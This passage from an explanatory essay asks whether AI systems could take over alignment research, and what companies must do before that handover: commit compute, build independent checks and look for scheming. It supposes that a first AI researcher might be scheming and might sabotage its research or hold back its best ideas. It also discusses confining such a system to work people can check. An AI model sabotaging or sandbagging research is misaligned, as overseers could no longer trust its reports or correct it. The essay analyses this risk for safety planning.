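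Even this would not show what happens once AI systems are much better researchers than people. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that 80,000 Hours describes as working on the alignment of superintelligence. According to his interviewer, Tom Reed, Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and thinks nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' plans will survive it. The August study came after the June interview but does not address this concern, because it used models that people can still understand.

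### Would companies use their AI for alignment?

An AI system trusted to do research will do little for safety if its owner has it work on capabilities. AI companies assign most of their human researchers to capabilities today, and they may do the same with AI researchers. The first company to build an AI system as good as its own staff will probably have a rival only months behind, so it could cite competition as a reason to hurry, as companies do now.

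The company might reply that even a small share of so much labour would be enough. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on alignment. If AI then gives it the equivalent of 20,000 researchers in the same proportions, 1,000 will work on alignment, as many as the whole company had before. But the other 19,000 will work on capabilities, so the systems that need aligning will also arrive much sooner. Whether 5% is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as systems improve, which nobody knows.

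A shortage of computing power could favour alignment research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, so a company short of chips might find more alignment work for its AI researchers to do. This advantage would disappear if preventing scheming required changes to the first stage of training, because each experiment would then need a great deal of computing power.

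People's time will also be scarce. Suppose checking takes up a fifth of a research project, and only people can do it. If AI makes everything else 100 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8

so a company that wants more than this has to find faster ways to check, or do less checking. Capability researchers can often let a test score decide, so they will have less trouble with this limit.

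How much companies are willing to spend could make a large difference. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. This is his personal estimate, but if he is even roughly right, it would be a mistake to assume that companies will make the effort without pressure.

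### Work that has to come before the handover

People can already leave some alignment research to AI. If a fault has several good tests and a training run takes half an hour, agents can look for a fix more cheaply than people can. A researcher who plans to spend next year improving a model's scores on tests of flattery could reasonably leave that to agents and instead work on faults that have no tests yet.

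People need ways to check research done by AI before they rely on it. Agents can help develop these checks, but people need independent evidence that they work, such as results from the exercises with hidden errors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every safety claim as provisional until other teams have tried hard to disprove it, and rewarding those teams at least as well as the people who make discoveries. A company that wants outside teams to do this in 2028 has to find them, pay them and give them access to its models well before then.

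Reviewers also need to see how an agent reached its conclusions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that checking only the surface of finished work leaves the reasoning behind it unchecked. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing the results, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. Researchers can set rules like this now, while they still understand the work well enough to tell whether the rules help.

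People also need reason to trust the first system, Agent 0, before they hand alignment research over to it, because they can't rely on its own assurances. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were very unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AI systems to do this research would probably resemble them if they arrived soon. If he is wrong, Agent 0 might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith considers limiting a scheming system to work that people can check very thoroughly, but he finds the idea frightening and would look for a different plan first. People and weaker AI systems therefore have to begin the research on detecting scheming, and leaving it until what Byrnes calls the endgame would be risky.

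Companies should also commit computing power in advance. A promise to make safety a priority is too vague, because a company could count work that makes its products more reliable for customers. It would be more useful to promise a specific share of computing power, say a third for the first year, along with enough staff time to review what the agents produce. The company would also define which research counts and let an outside auditor check the records. If it waits to decide until it has a capable AI researcher, every hour spent on alignment will be one that could instead help it get ahead of its rivals.
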